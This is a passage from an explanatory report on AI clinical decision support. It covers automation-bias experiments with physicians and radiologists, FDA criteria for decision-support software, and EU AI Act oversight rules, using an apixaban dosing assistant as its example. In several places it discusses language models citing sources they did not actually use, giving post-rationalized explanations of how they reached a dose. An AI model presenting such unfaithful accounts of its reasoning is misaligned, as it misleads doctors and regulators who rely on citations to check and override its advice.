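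The cues showed physicians where to be careful, which could help them decide what to check. But the trial tested both cues together, so we don't know whether the general warning or the traffic light produced the effect. The light also depends on other models. If all three have learned the same mistake, or rate the answer by how convincing it looks, the doctor will see green beside an error. Half the recommendations in the trial were also wrong, so the physicians had more errors to catch than they would with a good system, where an error might appear once in a hundred answers and attention could easily lapse.

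*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer. They saw suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
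|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists resisted bad suggestions better, but still got fewer than half of those mammograms right. They had the image in front of them throughout, which is like having the source already open, but this was evidently not enough to make them judge the evidence independently. The comparison with cited text is loose, because reading a mammogram takes much more judgement than finding a weight threshold in a label.

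Good advice also has large benefits, so doctors can't simply ignore these systems. The review of medical education cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals. Correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, while incorrect advice made them less accurate than they were without it. The review describes a tenfold increase in the probability of a correct decision, but this figure probably refers to the odds, because a probability can rise tenfold only if it starts at 10% or less.

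These experiments varied whether the advice was right but not whether it came with sources, so they can't show how many errors a well-made evidence chain would help doctors catch. But the medical education review reports that adding explanations to AI advice doesn't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increases trust in wrong recommendations. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* also notes that most of the randomised evidence comes from written cases or structured tasks. A doctor in a busy clinic has less time to check, but also has a patient who can say that they were never told to stop a drug or that they weigh 10 kg more than the record shows.

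### What US law requires

In the United States, whether a doctor can check the reasons for a recommendation helps to determine whether the FDA regulates the software as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some decision-support software from the legal definition of a device. Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a presentation by two FDA officials, list the four criteria that software must meet:

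1. It is not intended to acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from diagnostic and monitoring equipment.
2. It is intended to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's results or a clinical guideline.
3. It is intended to support or provide recommendations to a health professional.
4. It is intended to let the professional "independently review the basis" for those recommendations, so that the professional doesn't rely primarily on them.

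If software fails a criterion, the FDA can regulate it as a device. The agency's guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains how it interprets the criteria. The FDA published the guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January, and its website still listed the January version in September. The guidance is not binding, and developers may meet the fourth criterion in ways it does not describe.

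An apixaban assistant for doctors could plausibly fall outside FDA's device rules. It would read notes and laboratory results instead of analysing a raw heart tracing, and FDA lists software whose recommendations follow a drug's current label as an example of what the rules exclude. Naming a single dose would normally be a problem, because the agency interprets the third criterion as covering software that offers options, not software that gives a specific treatment instruction. But it does not intend to enforce the device requirements where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The same tool would be a device if the developer offered it to patients.

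#### What counts as the basis for a recommendation?

For the fourth criterion, the agency recommends that developers provide:

- the software's purpose, intended users and intended patients
- the medical information it needs, and how users should obtain it
- a plain-language account of how the developer built and tested the algorithm, including the data and the results of clinical studies
- relevant facts about the patient, including any that are missing or unexpected

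FDA also wants software to identify its sources, including the date or version of guidelines, and to present them without overloading the reader. In its example, kidney-disease software describes how the patient's details match a guideline's criteria and reports missing inputs. The apixaban evidence chain would do most of this, including reporting that the test for antiphospholipid syndrome is missing.

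In places, the guidance comes close to recommending causal use. It recommends identifying the inputs that the software used to generate its recommendations, and states that this will help a professional to understand "how the logic was applied for the patient". A program that counts the three apixaban criteria can meet this recommendation by displaying the count, which is also a faithful account of its calculation. A language model can produce the same display after reaching the dose another way. The guidance doesn't recommend that developers test whether a cited passage influenced the output, and it allows them to describe the algorithm by its general approach, such as machine learning. The most natural reading is therefore that the law requires a basis that a doctor can review, not a faithful record of the computation. One could still argue that a post-rationalized citation misstates the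 basis, since the model never relied on that passage.

#### Automation bias and urgent decisions

FDA defines automation bias as over-reliance on an automated system's suggestion. It distinguishes errors of commission, where a doctor follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, where a doctor fails to act because the software gave no prompt. FDA reasons that this bias increases in urgent situations because the user has too little time to consider other information, so it holds that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions doesn't meet the fourth criterion. Software that estimates a patient's general risk of future heart trouble may therefore not be regulated as a device, but software that predicts an event in the next 24 hours will be. By the same logic, advice on the routine apixaban dose could qualify, but advice on reversing the drug during a brain haemorrhage could not.

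The agency previously counted time-critical use against software under the third criterion. According to an article in the National Law Review, the 6 January version removed most of that language but left some in at least one place, perhaps by oversight. In March, Faruq and Deoras confirmed that the agency now considers time-critical use under the fourth criterion instead.

The guidance cites only a 2004 aerospace conference paper for its account of automation bias. The newer trials are better evidence for the agency's concern, but they also suggest that its rule on urgency covers only part of the problem. The physicians and radiologists in those studies followed wrong advice on fictitious cases and test images, where no patient was waiting for treatment. Doctors can therefore accept a wrong answer even when they have enough time to review a tool's sources.

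### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems. These include medical devices, if the device rules require an outside body to assess them. Article 13 requires such a system to be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and to come with instructions that cover its accuracy and limitations. Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or override its output.

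These duties don't yet apply to medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them:

| Systems | High-risk duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and health insurance pricing | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under the laws listed in Annex I, including medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

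Systems already on the market by then generally fall under the duties only if their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that, since 2 August 2026, a transparency duty has required providers to make sure people know when they are interacting with an AI system. This duty does not require providers to tell patients where a chatbot's advice came from.

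The rules for medical devices could change again before 2028. The Omnibus allows the Commission to limit particular AI Act requirements where product law already gives equivalent protection. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would simplify the medical device rules and amend the list in Annex I through which the Act applies to those devices.

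Articles 13 and 14 don't require a faithful account of the computation either. They concern whether people can interpret and override an output, and a supported citation can help with both even if the model never used the passage. The duty to explain limitations may still matter for faithfulness, because a developer whose tests show that the model often cites passages it didn't use has found a limitation that affects how doctors should interpret the citations. The developer should arguably tell doctors in the instructions that a citation shows where they can check a claim but may not show where the model got it.
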